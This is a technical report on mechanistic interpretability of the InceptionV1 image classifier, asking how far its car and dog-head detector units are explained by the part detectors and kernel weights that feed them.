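# Car and Dog-Head Detectors in Image Classifiers: How Far They Are Explained by the Parts That Feed Them

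## What an object detector is and what it would mean to explain one

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each category in a fixed list. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced GoogLeNet, which later writers mostly call InceptionV1. It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and scores it against 1,000 categories, about a hundred of them kinds of dog. Like other neural networks, it is a stack of layers, each doing simple arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, come from training on labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection.

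During training, the image classifier InceptionV1 developed an element in its middle layers that responds strongly to cars, and others that respond to dog heads. This report calls such elements "object detectors", a term also commonly used for software that draws boxes around the objects in a photograph. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reported that the weights show how the car detector draws on detectors of windows and wheels, and how dog-head detectors draw on separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing heads. In a parts account like this, the detector fires because named part detectors feed it, each from a particular position. Whether a parts account explains the detector depends on how much we require of an explanation, and settling that requires looking at the arithmetic.

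### What a convolutional layer computes

Most layers of InceptionV1 are convolutional. A convolutional layer takes in a stack of grids of numbers and outputs another stack. Each grid belongs to one unit, also called a neuron or channel, which is a single detector applied at every position of the image. The number at each position is the unit's activation, or how strongly it responds there. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) explain in a review of deep learning that the same detector is used everywhere because a pattern that can appear in one part of an image can appear in any other.

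The link from an input unit to an output unit is a kernel, a small grid of weights with one weight per relative position. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe the procedure. The kernel slides across the input unit's grid. At each stop every weight multiplies the activation beneath it, and the products add up to a single number. Each input unit has its own kernel, and the layer sums the results over all of them. It then adds a constant, the bias, and turns anything negative into zero, a step known as ReLU (for "rectified linear unit"). In symbols, the activation of output unit *j* at position *p* is

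$$y_j(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b_j + \sum_i \sum_d w_{ij}(d)\, x_i(p+d)\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the grid of input unit *i*, $b_j$ is the bias, and $w_{ij}(d)$ is the weight in the kernel from *i* to *j* at offset *d* from the centre.

The index *i* specifies which pattern a weight applies to, and the offset *d* specifies where. A large positive weight from a wheel detector in the bottom row of a kernel means that a wheel below the centre raises the activation, and a negative weight in the top row means that a wheel above the centre lowers it. This reading assumes that the kernel isn't flipped. Convolution in signal processing flips the kernel before sliding it, but deep learning software doesn't (the documentation of PyTorch's *Conv2d*, a standard implementation, specifies the unflipped operation). Dumoulin and Visin point out that the two are interchangeable for a learned kernel, since training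 would find the mirrored weights. The convention still matters for working out from the weights whether the windows go above the wheels, because flipping the kernel swaps above and below.

What a unit detects depends on its bias as well as its kernels. In an invented example, a car detector has two inputs, a window detector and a wheel detector, each giving 1 where its part is and 0 elsewhere. The window kernel has +1 above the centre and −1 below it, the wheel kernel has the reverse, and the bias is −1. A window above a wheel gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the unit fires. Either part alone in its expected position gives 1 − 1 = 0, and a wheel above a window gives −3, which ReLU turns into 0. If the bias were 0, either part alone would make the unit fire, so it would detect windows or wheels with the same kernel weights.

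### InceptionV1 and its branches

After a few ordinary layers, InceptionV1 has nine blocks, named mixed3a through mixed5b. Szegedy and colleagues list each block's grid size and number of units.

| Grid | Distance between neighbouring positions, in image pixels | Layers, with number of units |
|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 | 8 | mixed3a (256), mixed3b (480) |
| 14 × 14 | 16 | mixed4a (512), mixed4b (512), mixed4c (512), mixed4d (528), mixed4e (832) |
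| 7 × 7 | 32 | mixed5a (832), mixed5b (1,024) |

The network averages the last grid over all positions, and one further layer turns that average into the 1,000 scores. A unit's short name gives its layer and number, so the car detector, 4c:447, is unit 447 of mixed4c.

Each block has four parallel branches. In mixed4c, which receives the 512 units of mixed4b, the first branch applies 1×1 kernels and yields 128 units. The second reduces the 512 inputs to 128 intermediate units, then applies 3×3 kernels to yield 256 units. The third reduces them to 24 and applies 5×5 kernels to yield 64 units. The fourth takes the maximum over each 3×3 neighbourhood, then applies a 1×1 step to yield another 64. Reducing the inputs first saves computation, because large kernels over hundreds of inputs require many operations.

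The branch a unit belongs to limits how much layout its kernels can hold. A 1×1 kernel has no layout. A 5×5 kernel in mixed4c has five rows 16 pixels apart, so it can distinguish above from below, but only coarsely, and each of its inputs already covers a sizeable patch of the image. Detectors of the same type also tend to occur in the same branch. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) found all 30 curve-related units of mixed3b in its 5×5 branch, which has 96 of the layer's 480 units. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) found mostly animal features in the 5×5 branches of mixed4b to mixed4e, though these features were learned combinations of units rather than single units.

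The squeeze makes the weights hard to read. The 5×5 kernels of mixed4c take input from 24 intermediate units, and so few units carrying so much information tend to be hard to name. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, therefore multiply the two steps together and show the product, called expanded weights, as if the 512 earlier units fed the output directly. *Zoom In* shows weights of this kind too. Expanded weights leave out the ReLU between the two steps, so the published weights for units behind a squeeze only approximate the formula above and can mislead. *Visualizing Weights* gives the example of mixed3b units that respond to object boundaries. These units take input from detectors of a change from fine to coarse texture and from detectors of the opposite change. Fine texture two layers back excites one set of detectors and inhibits the other at the same place,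 so its influence nearly cancels in the expanded weights, even though it is strong in the running network.

### How a unit gets its name

Training sets a unit's weights but doesn't label the unit. People choose the label by looking at images, which they get in two main ways.

Dataset examples are real photographs chosen by how strongly they make the unit fire. Their weakness is that a photograph contains many things, and the one a person notices may have nothing to do with the activation. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used the nine strongest examples for each unit of an earlier classifier. For one unit, the nine image patches seemed to have little in common until they projected the activations back onto the pixels and found that the unit was responding to grass in the background.

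Feature visualization creates an image that activates a unit instead of finding an existing one. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) start from random noise, compute how a small change in each pixel would alter the unit's activation, adjust the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeat. They can do this for the unit at one position, but they usually did it for its whole grid. What appears in the image is there because it raised the activation, so the method separates what causes the unit to activate from what merely accompanies those causes.

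Optimising an image to excite a unit without constraints yields fine-grained noise that makes the unit fire but resembles nothing, so researchers have to penalise the noise, or else jitter, rotate and rescale the image between steps. A single image may also show only one of the things that excite the unit. The plain visualization for unit 4a:143 had eyes and downward curves, so one could reasonably have called the unit a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several images that were made to differ from one another, some had no eyes, and fur texture seemed a better description. Dataset examples broadly supported this, and included a spoon with a texture and colour close to dog fur.

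So each method can be used to check the other, which is necessary in the middle layers. Bozoukov found feature visualizations in the mixed4 layers very abstract and relied on dataset examples to make sense of them, though the two usually agreed. *Visualizing Weights* compares a feature visualization to a variable name that someone assigns while reverse-engineering a compiled program. The comparison is apt, but it should cause some worry, because a program runs the same under a wrong variable name, and "a wheel detector feeds the car detector" contains two names that could be wrong in this way.

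### From a hierarchy of parts to circuits

The idea that networks build objects out of parts is older than the work on InceptionV1. LeCun and colleagues describe a hierarchy in which edges form motifs, motifs form parts, and parts form objects. They trace the architecture to the neocognitron, an earlier network of similar design, and to the simple and complex cells of visual neuroscience. Distill, the online journal that published *Zoom In*, called this hierarchy the "original narrative of deep learning" in its introduction to the surrounding series of articles, and noted that some researchers had since come to doubt it. These researchers suspected that classifiers rely mainly on texture and local structure, or that people had misread the units that seemed meaningful.

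Zeiler and Fergus had given the narrative some visual support. In their network, layer 2 responded to corners, layer 3 to textures, layer 4 to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects in varied poses. This is evidence about the order in which kinds of detector appear, but it doesn't show that the dog-face unit uses eyes and a nose in the right arrangement. A unit that added up fur and dark round spots from anywhere nearby might well pick out the same nine photographs.

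Olah and colleagues looked for the answer in the weights. They proposed that the basic elements of a network are features, each a single unit or a weighted combination of units in a layer, and that features are connected by weights to form circuits. A circuit is a subset of the network's features together with the weighted connections between them. In a convolutional layer, each connection is a kernel. They called the proposal speculative, but in their optimistic version of it, one can "literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights."

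Reading a unit's weights roughly means ranking its inputs by the size of their weights, keeping the largest, naming each from its feature visualization, and looking at where the positive and negative weights fall in each kernel. A unit in the 5×5 branch of mixed4c has 512 inputs with 25 positions each, or 12,800 expanded weights. An account that names five inputs covers 125 of them, about one percent. *Visualizing Weights* acknowledges that there is a long tail of small weights, that looking through it becomes impractical, and that it is not known how much of the explanation lies there.

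Polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things, make the weights harder to interpret. Unit 4e:55, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues observe that when a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, one kernel represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. They attribute such units to superposition, in which a network spreads a feature across many units that also represent other features. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* still treats superposition as a main challenge to reading weights directly in language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues avoid the long tail of small weights by training models in which most weights are zero. InceptionV1 was not trained this way, so it still has that long tail.

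### Three claims of rising strength

Someone who says the car detector is understood may be making any of three claims, which are easy to confuse.

The response claim is that cars make the unit fire and other things mostly do not. It describes the unit's behaviour, so it would hold however that behaviour came about.

The wiring claim is that the unit's largest weights come from detectors of car parts, in a layout that suits a car. This goes beyond the response claim because different wiring could produce the same response. Olah and colleagues say that the network could have detected dog heads from a jumble of eyes, fur and snout, almost regardless of their positions.

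The prediction claim is that knowing those parts and that layout is enough to predict the unit's activation on any image, and how its response will change if someone edits the weights. Olah and colleagues accept the second prediction as a fair test. They argue that circuits are falsifiable because anyone who understands one should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

The prediction claim can be false even if the wiring claim is true. Each input adds its weight times its activation to the sum, so a large weight from a unit that seldom fires may matter less than a modest weight from one that fires often. Thousands of small weights can together add more to the sum than five large ones. The bias can turn "windows and wheels" into "windows or wheels", as in the invented example. If the "wheel detector" also fires for other round things, a prediction based on the wheels in a photograph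 will go wrong even where the kernel is exactly as described.

The full formula, with every weight in it, meets the prediction claim in a useless way. It predicts the activation perfectly because it is the computation. An account in terms of parts is useful because it is much shorter, and it should be judged by how closely it predicts the activation. Its accuracy will be a matter of degree and may differ between ordinary photographs and unusual ones.

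Feature visualizations and dataset examples can establish the response claim for the car detector, and they are also needed to check the names of its inputs. Once those names are checked, inspecting the weights can establish the wiring claim. The prediction claim requires an intervention: running the circuit with the rest of the network cut away, switching off the parts (ablation), rearranging the parts in an image, or rebuilding the detector by hand from the account alone and seeing whether it behaves like the original.

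## What the weights show for the car detector

Unit 4c:447, which fires for cars, is the best-known example of a detector explained by the parts that feed it. Olah and colleagues trace it to three units in the previous layer, mixed4b, which they name windows (4b:237), wheels (4b:373) and car body (4b:491). Each feeds the car detector through a kernel, and together the three kernels have roughly the layout of a car.

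| Input unit | Name | Effect at the top of the kernel | Effect at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4b:237 | windows | excites | inhibits |
| 4b:373 | wheels | inhibits | excites |
| 4b:491 | car body | excites | excites more strongly |

The car detector is a favourable case. Olah and colleagues treat it as a pure unit, one that responds to a single thing, whereas the next layer spreads the car feature over units that mainly detect dogs. They also presented it as an illustration, so we can't infer from it how neat the average unit is.

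### Where the units sit

Top and bottom in the table are relative to the position at which the network is evaluating the car detector, not to the photograph. If the unit numbers of mixed4c start from 0 and run through its branches in the order Szegedy and colleagues list them, the 5×5 branch holds units 384 to 447 and the car detector is the last of them. In that case, the top row of the detector's kernels is 64 pixels above the bottom row, more than a quarter of the image's height.

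By the same count, mixed4b's windows and wheels units are in the 3×3 branch and its car-body unit is in the pooling branch. Pooling keeps only the largest value in each 3×3 neighbourhood, so the car-body unit has no spatial layout of its own, and what excites it may lie anywhere in that neighbourhood.

All three units can also respond to more of the image than their names suggest. The kernel sizes and strides that Szegedy and colleagues give imply that a unit in either of these branches of mixed4b can depend on a patch up to 203 pixels wide, which is most of the picture. Pixels near the edge of the patch usually matter much less than those in the middle because they reach the unit by fewer paths. Still, the architecture allows the "windows" unit to respond more strongly to windows with a car underneath them. If it does, the network has already done part of the car detection by mixed4b, and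 the three kernels describe only the last step.

### What the layout is evidence of

According to *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), Olah and colleagues took the three units of mixed4b with the largest weights to the car detector and found that they represented car features. They chose the units by weight, not because they looked like car parts, and such a match would be unlikely by chance. If 25 of mixed4b's 512 units had something to do with cars (an invented figure), three units drawn at random would all be car units about once in 10,000 draws.

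Almost any car detector would have its largest weights from windows, wheels and bodywork, even one that added up evidence of a car from anywhere nearby. The signs of the weights are more informative. A unit that ignored position would have positive weights from the windows unit in every row, but this one has negative weights at the bottom.

*Visualizing Weights* has a second picture of the car unit that doesn't depend on choosing three inputs. Each position of the kernel has 512 weights, one for each unit of mixed4b. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues treat the 512 weights at each position as one combined feature and generate an image that excites it, producing a grid of small images. They report that the car unit broadly responds to window features above wheel features.

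This is better evidence for the layout than the three kernels are, because all 512 inputs contribute to every image. But Voss and colleagues point out that if the weights at one position respond to several very different things, a single image won't capture them all. So even if the image shows a grid of windows and wheels, the unit may also respond to something else in the same places.

A network's architecture can also produce a difference between the top and bottom of a kernel. Voss and colleagues found that in models that average over all positions after their last convolutional layer, as InceptionV1 does, the weights of the last few layers form horizontal bands. They show this for eight units of mixed5b's 5×5 branch. Banding probably doesn't explain the car detector, because the detector is in mixed4c, four blocks earlier than mixed5b, and banding alone wouldn't put windows above wheels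 rather than below. Comparing the detector's kernels with those of the other 63 units in its branch would help to check this.

### Choosing inputs by the size of their weights

Three of 512 inputs is about 0.6 percent, or 75 of the unit's 12,800 expanded weights. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, ask what justifies leaving out the other connections. With so many weights, it is sensible to start from the largest, but two features of the arithmetic make it less clear which ones those are.

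A kernel has 25 weights, so ranking kernels requires summarizing each as a single number, and the order can depend on which summary is used. Suppose every weight in one kernel is 0.1, while another kernel has a single weight of 1 and the rest are zero. The even kernel ranks higher by the average size of its weights, which is 0.1 compared with 0.04 for the concentrated kernel. The concentrated kernel ranks higher by the square root of the sum of squared weights, which is 1 compared with 0.5 for the even kernel. A part that the car detector uses at only one or two positions could therefore rank high or low depending on the measure.

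The other, more basic difficulty is that the size of a weight is meaningful only relative to how strongly the input unit tends to fire. If we double all the weights and the bias that feed a unit of mixed4b, and halve every weight that leads out of it, the unit's activations double but no later activation changes, because ReLU and max pooling scale with their inputs. The kernel from that unit to the car detector is now half the size it was, and the unit may have dropped out of the top three. Training may keep units on roughly comparable scales, but one would have to measure the activations to know.

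### The bottleneck and the ignored ReLU

The kernels in the picture are expanded weights, which skip over the branch's 24 intermediate units and the ReLU that follows them. Write $R_{ki}$ for the weight from input unit *i* to intermediate unit *k*, $c_k$ for that intermediate unit's bias, and $K_k(d)$ for the weight from intermediate unit *k* to the car detector at offset *d*. The car detector, with bias *b*, then computes

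$$h_k(p) = \max\Big(0,\; c_k + \sum_i R_{ki}\, x_i(p)\Big), \qquad y(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_{k}\sum_d K_k(d)\, h_k(p+d)\Big)$$

Leaving out the first of the two maximum operations makes it possible to multiply the steps together, and the expanded weight from input *i* at offset *d* is

$$w_i(d) = \sum_{k=1}^{24} K_k(d)\, R_{ki}$$

In practice, Voss and colleagues get the same numbers by removing each non-linear step, or replacing it with the nearest linear one, and then calculating gradients through the model.

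Expanding the weights one layer further back can make a unit considerably easier to understand. Unit 3b:208, for example, responds to a black-and-white centre. Its strongest inputs are five units that each distinguish black and white from colour, and listing them doesn't explain much. The expanded weights show that together these inputs make the unit respond to an absence of colour in the middle. Without this expansion, describing the car detector would mean naming 24 intermediate units, each of which mixes all 512 inputs.

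The bottleneck also restricts what the expanded weights can be. The rank of a table of numbers is how many of its rows are independent, with the rest being weighted sums of those. The car detector's expanded weights form a table with 25 rows, one for each position, and 512 columns, one for each input. Its rank could never exceed 25, and the bottleneck lowers that limit only to 24. The restriction is much greater for all 64 units in the branch together. Their stacked tables have 1,600 rows and could otherwise have a rank of up to 512, but every row is a weighted sum of the input weights of the same 24 intermediate units, so the rank is at most 24.

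The whole branch receives 24 numbers per position instead of 512. If two units of mixed4b have similar weights into the 24 intermediate units, they end up with similar kernels to the car detector, even if they detect different things. Training also could not have given the car detector strong weights from three inputs and zero from the other 509. At each position, 24 adjustable numbers would have to satisfy 509 conditions, which in general is possible only if all the weights are zero, including the three that should be strong. Some of the long tail of small weights is therefore an unavoidable result of the bottleneck.

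The car detector shares its 24 intermediate units with the units that carry the animal features Bozoukov found in this branch. So the fur and leg detectors in mixed4b probably have some expanded weights to the car detector, even if connecting fur to cars serves no purpose.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study this effect in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They use "interference weight" for a connection that arises only because features share space. One of their small models is trained to imitate a layer with 128 inputs while passing everything through a 16-dimensional bottleneck, a compression of eight to one. (The car detector's branch compresses by about 21 to one.) In that model, the interference weights and the useful weights overlap in size, so any cutoff based on size keeps some interference weights and discards some useful ones. Olah, Turner and Conerly describe their results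 as very preliminary, and their model has no ReLU at the bottleneck. It is still the closest available analogue to the car detector, and it suggests that the small weights are a mix of noise and signal.

Ignoring the ReLU also makes the signs of the weights ambiguous. For example, the weight from the windows unit is negative at the bottom of the kernel. This could be because windows excite an intermediate unit that inhibits the car detector, so that windows at the bottom lower the detector's activation, as the picture suggests. It could also be because windows suppress an intermediate unit that excites the car detector. Windows at the bottom could then only cancel excitation from other inputs, and would have no effect if the intermediate unit were already at zero.

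A positive weight is ambiguous in the same way. Windows at the top may excite the car detector through an intermediate unit, or they may switch off an intermediate unit that was inhibiting it. Both give the same expanded weight, because the product of two negative weights is positive. Each of the published kernels sums 24 such products, very likely of both kinds. Voss and colleagues mention ways to separate them, such as finding the largest gradient one unit can have on another or taking the gradient on a particular image, but leave these for later work.

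### An invented car detector

A small example with made-up numbers shows what kernels like these can do. Suppose the car detector has only three inputs and a bias of −3. Each kernel has three rows, and all the weights within a row are the same.

| Input | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| windows | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| car body | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| wheels | −2 | 0 | +2 |

Each part gives an activation of 1 at one position unless the description says otherwise.

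| What is in view | Windows | Body | Wheels | Sum with bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright car: windows at top, body in middle, wheels at bottom | +2 | +1 | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| The same car upside down | −2 | +1 | −2 | −6 | 0 |
| All three parts side by side in the middle row | 0 | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Scattered parts: windows top left, body in middle, wheels bottom right | +2 | +1 | +2 | 2 | 2 |
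| Upright car, body not detected | +2 | 0 | +2 | 1 | 1 |
| Upright car, wheels hidden | +2 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheels hidden, windows twice as strong | +4 | +1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Windows alone, three times as strong | +6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The detector clearly rejects the upside-down car. It doesn't reject every jumbled arrangement of car parts, because its weights are the same from left to right, so moving parts sideways doesn't change its response. The published description of 4c:447 also describes the parts in terms of top and bottom.

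The last four rows of the table matter more for the phrase "windows and wheels". The detector fires when the body is missing. It does not fire when the wheels are missing, unless the windows are twice as strong, in which case it fires as strongly as for a complete car. Very strong windows alone, perhaps from a glass-fronted building, activate it more than a complete car does. None of this is visible in the kernels, which have exactly the layout that the parts account describes.

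If every input were always either 0 or 1, a bias of −4 would turn the detector into a true logical AND, which fires only if all three parts are present. The complete car would give 1, and removing any part would give 0 or less. But a ReLU unit's output has no upper limit, so a strong enough input with a positive weight can overcome any negative bias alone. With a bias of −4, windows need only exceed a strength of 2. A weighted sum with a threshold adds up evidence, so strong evidence of one kind can make up for missing evidence of another.

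Olah and colleagues say that some circuits in the network implement AND, OR or XOR over visual features, but they describe the car detector only as a unit that responds to wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. Whether it behaves like an AND on real photographs depends on its bias, which they don't give, and on how much its inputs vary in strength.

The example also suggests that the negative weights may do more to locate cars than to tell cars from other things. In traffic, where one car stands behind another, the wheels of the far car appear above the windows of the near one. A detector with positive weights in every row would give 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 at the point between them and so report a car there. With the kernels in the table, the sum is −2 − 2 − 3 = −7, so the detector does not fire. This is a guess about 4c:447. The more obvious explanation, that the negative weights serve to reject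 upside-down cars, fits the published layout equally well, but the training photographs contain few upside-down cars and much more traffic, so learning to reject them would have helped the network little.

### From weights to contributions

Even exact weights would not show how much each input contributes, because that also depends on how often the input fires. For example, an input with a weight of 2 that fires with strength 1 on 1% of photographs contributes 0.02 on average. An input with a weight of 0.2 that fires with the same strength on 50% of photographs contributes 0.1 on average, which is five times as much.

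That comparison depends on which photographs are used. If the rarely active input is a wheel detector, it will fire on most pictures of cars, and its contribution to those will be much larger than the other input's. Averaging over all kinds of pictures shows what usually sets the level of the sum, whereas averaging over pictures of cars shows more about what makes the unit fire. An input that is equally active in every picture adds a constant, which acts as part of the bias and doesn't help distinguish cars from anything else, however large it is.

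The combined effect of the small weights depends mainly on whether they have the same sign. Suppose the 75 weights from the three named inputs are all +0.1, the other 12,725 are all 0.01 in size, and every input has activation 1 everywhere. The named inputs then contribute 7.5. If the small weights have random signs, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 1.1 in either direction, which one could reasonably treat as noise. If they are all positive, they add up to 127, and the three named inputs have only a minor influence on the unit.

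Reality must lie between these extremes, since most inputs are inactive on any given image and trained weights aren't random. On a photograph of a car, units of mixed4b that respond to headlights, shiny surfaces or roads would tend to fire together, so the active inputs are not a random selection. Giving all of these units positive weights to a car detector would also help the network recognize cars during training. Interference weights from animal units would add little on such a photograph, because those units would mostly be inactive, but they would matter if a dog were sitting next to the car.

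Instead of naming three inputs or inspecting all 12,800 weights, one can factor the weights of a unit, or of a group of units, into a few components. Voss and colleagues do this and find that a handful of components often accounts for much of the variation. For instance, six detectors of the boundary between fine and coarse texture reduce largely to two components, one for each kind of texture, and each component is a weighted combination of several earlier units. A "windows" component for the car detector might similarly combine 4b:237 with weaker window-like inputs, so the explanation would cover part of the tail without getting much longer. But a component can mix unrelated things, and it doesn't correspond to anything that passes through a ReLU by itself. Each unit also gets its own set of components, which makes it hard to connect one unit's explanation to the next.

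The actual share of the three parts can be calculated. The ignored ReLU does not prevent this, because on a single photograph each of the 24 intermediate units is either on or off at each position. Dropping the units that are off and multiplying out the weights of the rest gives the contribution of each of the 512 inputs. Together with the biases, these contributions add up exactly to the sum that enters the car detector's final ReLU. Each contribution equals the input's activation times the gradient of that sum with respect to the input. Repeating the calculation over many photographs, with and without cars, would give the share of 4b:237, 4b:373 and 4b:491 and how much it varies.

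Rajaram and colleagues use a score of this general type in an automatic search that picks out the same three units, but a ranking doesn't measure how much of the total those three supply. There appears to be no published figure for that share. Voss and colleagues cite polysemantic units as a reason to suspect that small weights in general could matter a lot.

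## What the weights show for the dog-head detectors

The car account covers a single step, from mixed4b to mixed4c. The dog-head account in *Zoom In* runs through four layers, from mixed3b to mixed4c. It also addresses how a detector comes to respond to the same object in different poses, which the car account does not cover. Olah and colleagues found units that handle left-facing and right-facing heads separately over three layers, and then units that respond to both.

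### Two mirrored pathways

Each pathway consists of units that respond to heads facing one way. Units in one pathway excite later units in the same pathway and inhibit those in the other. Olah and colleagues' diagram of the circuit contains fourteen units, and two close-up diagrams show what some of them do.

| Layer | Units in the diagram | Connections shown close up |
|---|---|---|
| mixed3b | 303, 404 | none |
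| mixed4a | 222, 234, 308, 325 | 222 and 308 feed 4b:429 and 4b:443; 222, 234 and 308 feed 4b:418, as does a further unit, 235 |
| mixed4b | 384, 409, 418, 429, 431, 443 | 429 and 443 respond to a head with a neck; 418 responds to heads facing either way |
| mixed4c | 254, 407 | none |

Unit 4b:418 combines the two directions before the last layer, while its neighbours 4b:429 and 4b:443 still distinguish them. All three units take input from the same two head units in mixed4a.

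If units are numbered by branch, as in the count used for the car detector, all six mixed4b units are in the 5×5 branch, which has only 64 of the layer's 512 units. This fits Bozoukov's finding that animal features dominate that branch. It also means the weights into these units are expanded weights, which leave out a ReLU.

The kernels feeding the head-with-neck units encode where the head sits relative to the neck. A dog facing left normally has its head to the left of its neck, and a head excites these units only on the side where a head facing that way belongs. A left-facing head to the right of the neck, as when a dog looks back over its shoulder, doesn't excite them. These kernels distinguish left from right, whereas the published car kernels distinguish only top from bottom.

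The two pathways should be copies of each other with left and right exchanged. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, use the word "equivariance" for this kind of symmetry, in which transforming the image has the same effect as exchanging the units. They found that rotated copies of a detector are common in the early layers of InceptionV1, and that mirrored pairs, such as left- and right-facing snout detectors, become common in the middle layers. Let *T* exchange each unit with its mirrored partner, and let $\bar d$ be the offset *d* with left and right exchanged. If the symmetry is exact, the weights satisfy

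$$w_{ij}(d) = w_{T(i)\,T(j)}(\bar d)$$

Anyone who knows the kernel between two left-facing units can therefore predict the kernel between their right-facing partners and check the prediction against the actual weights. The car account can't be checked this way. A good match makes it unlikely that the pattern in a kernel is an accident of training, though it doesn't show that the connection contributes much to the unit's activation. The match may also be imperfect, because one member of a family may be wired slightly differently or have an exception that the others lack, as *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* warns.

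### Mutual inhibition and XOR

Olah and colleagues say that the inhibition between the pathways sharpens the contrast between left and right and gives the circuit "some XOR like properties". XOR, or exclusive or, is true when exactly one of two conditions holds, whereas an ordinary OR is also true when both hold.

A simplified model shows where the XOR comes from. Let *L* and *R* be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, and let *k* be the strength of the inhibition. One layer of mutual inhibition followed by a sum gives

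$$L' = \max(0,\, L - kR), \qquad R' = \max(0,\, R - kL), \qquad U = L' + R'$$

| *L* | *R* | *U* without inhibition (*k* = 0) | *U* with *k* = 0.5 | *U* with *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

With *k* = 1, the model computes XOR exactly for inputs of 0 and 1. With *k* = 0.5, it computes OR, even though the pathways still inhibit each other. So negative weights between the pathways aren't enough to establish XOR, because the result depends on their size relative to the positive weights. *Zoom In* doesn't report these sizes for the dog-head circuit, and its wording is suitably cautious.

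Sharpening works even when the inhibition is moderate. If *L* = 1, *R* = 0.6 and *k* = 0.5, the first step gives 0.7 and 0.1, and the second gives 0.65 and 0. Two layers remove the weaker evidence for the wrong direction and keep most of the evidence for the correct one.

The model ignores position. In the network, the inhibition acts only at the offsets where a kernel has negative weights, so the responses to two dogs facing opposite ways in different parts of a photograph needn't cancel each other. Because the model also ignores the ReLU, the signs are ambiguous, as they are for the car.

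A dog looking straight at the camera is harder to explain, because its nearly symmetrical face should provide about equal evidence for both directions, and strong mutual inhibition would then cancel both. Yet Olah and colleagues describe the resulting detector as pose-invariant. If it fires for frontal faces, either the inhibition is fairly weak or evidence from those faces reaches it another way.

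### How the two directions combine

Olah and colleagues call the whole pattern "unioning over cases": the network detects two cases separately and then forms units that respond to either. The combining step has a symmetry of its own. A unit *u* that responds equally to both directions is its own mirrored partner, so the formula above requires the kernel from the left-facing unit *ℓ* to be the flipped copy of the kernel from its right-facing partner *r*:

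$$w_{\ell u}(d) = w_{r u}(\bar d)$$

*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* shows these flipped kernels for a pose-invariant dog-head detector. Mirroring a photograph swaps the activations of *ℓ* and *r* and flips their grids. The flipped kernels undo both changes, so the pair contributes the same amount at the mirrored position as at the original one. The article finds the same pattern in earlier layers, with rotation instead of mirroring. There, detectors of a green–purple contrast in several orientations combine into a detector of a green centre surrounded by purple, or the reverse.

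Olah and colleagues report that the flip in the dog-head circuit lets the snouts meet at one point, because the region in which a head excites the combined unit extends from the centre of the kernel in a different direction for each orientation. If the snout is at the centre, the rest of a left-facing head lies to its right, so the combined unit should presumably take left-facing heads from the right side of its kernel and right-facing heads from the left. Its activation then marks roughly where the snout is, whichever way the dog faces.

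On this reading, a left-facing head unit excites 4b:418 mainly from the right and excites the matching head-with-neck unit mainly from the left. That would rule out the possibility that the kernels are lopsided because the head unit tends to fire off-centre, since off-centre firing would shift all of its outgoing kernels in the same direction.

A union over cases is hard to distinguish from polysemanticity by its arithmetic. Unit 4e:55, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, could also have positive weights from separate detectors. Olah and colleagues call any unit that responds to several different cases "multifaceted", and they call it polysemantic if those cases are unrelated. Left- and right-facing dog heads are obviously related, but we judge that from what we know about dogs. The flipped kernels are better evidence that the network treats the two orientations as versions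 of one thing, since nothing would make the kernels for cat faces and car fronts mirror each other.

### The alternative of a jumble

Olah and colleagues find the circuit striking because training could easily have produced a detector for a jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They say they were somewhat surprised that gradient descent, the training procedure, instead produced a circuit that separates the two directions.

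A dog-head detector that responds equally to a head and its mirror image could still be detecting a jumble of parts. An eye detector that ignores direction responds equally to an eye and its mirror image, so its connection needs only a kernel that is the same on the left and the right. A detector built entirely from such inputs would respond equally to mirrored heads, as the circuit in *Zoom In* does. The evidence against a jumble is that there are direction-specific units between the parts and the final detector, and that one-sided kernels connect them.

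That evidence depends on the intermediate units being head detectors. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the slides for a talk, Olah (2020) notes that unit 4b:409 might be only a snout detector that covers a large area, or a detector of a kind of fur found on heads. He answers that the unit's feature visualization shows a snout, eyes and fur in an overall arrangement.

Networks sometimes reach mirror invariance by something close to a jumble. In *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024) studied AlexNet, an earlier ImageNet classifier, using 225 computer-generated objects seen from nine angles between left and right profile. They scored each layer on how far its activations distinguish different views while treating mirrored views alike, with a maximum score of 1. For faces, animals, chairs, tools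 and airplanes, the score stayed below 0.1 in the convolutional layers and rose above 0.6 in the next layer, fc6, where each unit takes input from every position in the image.

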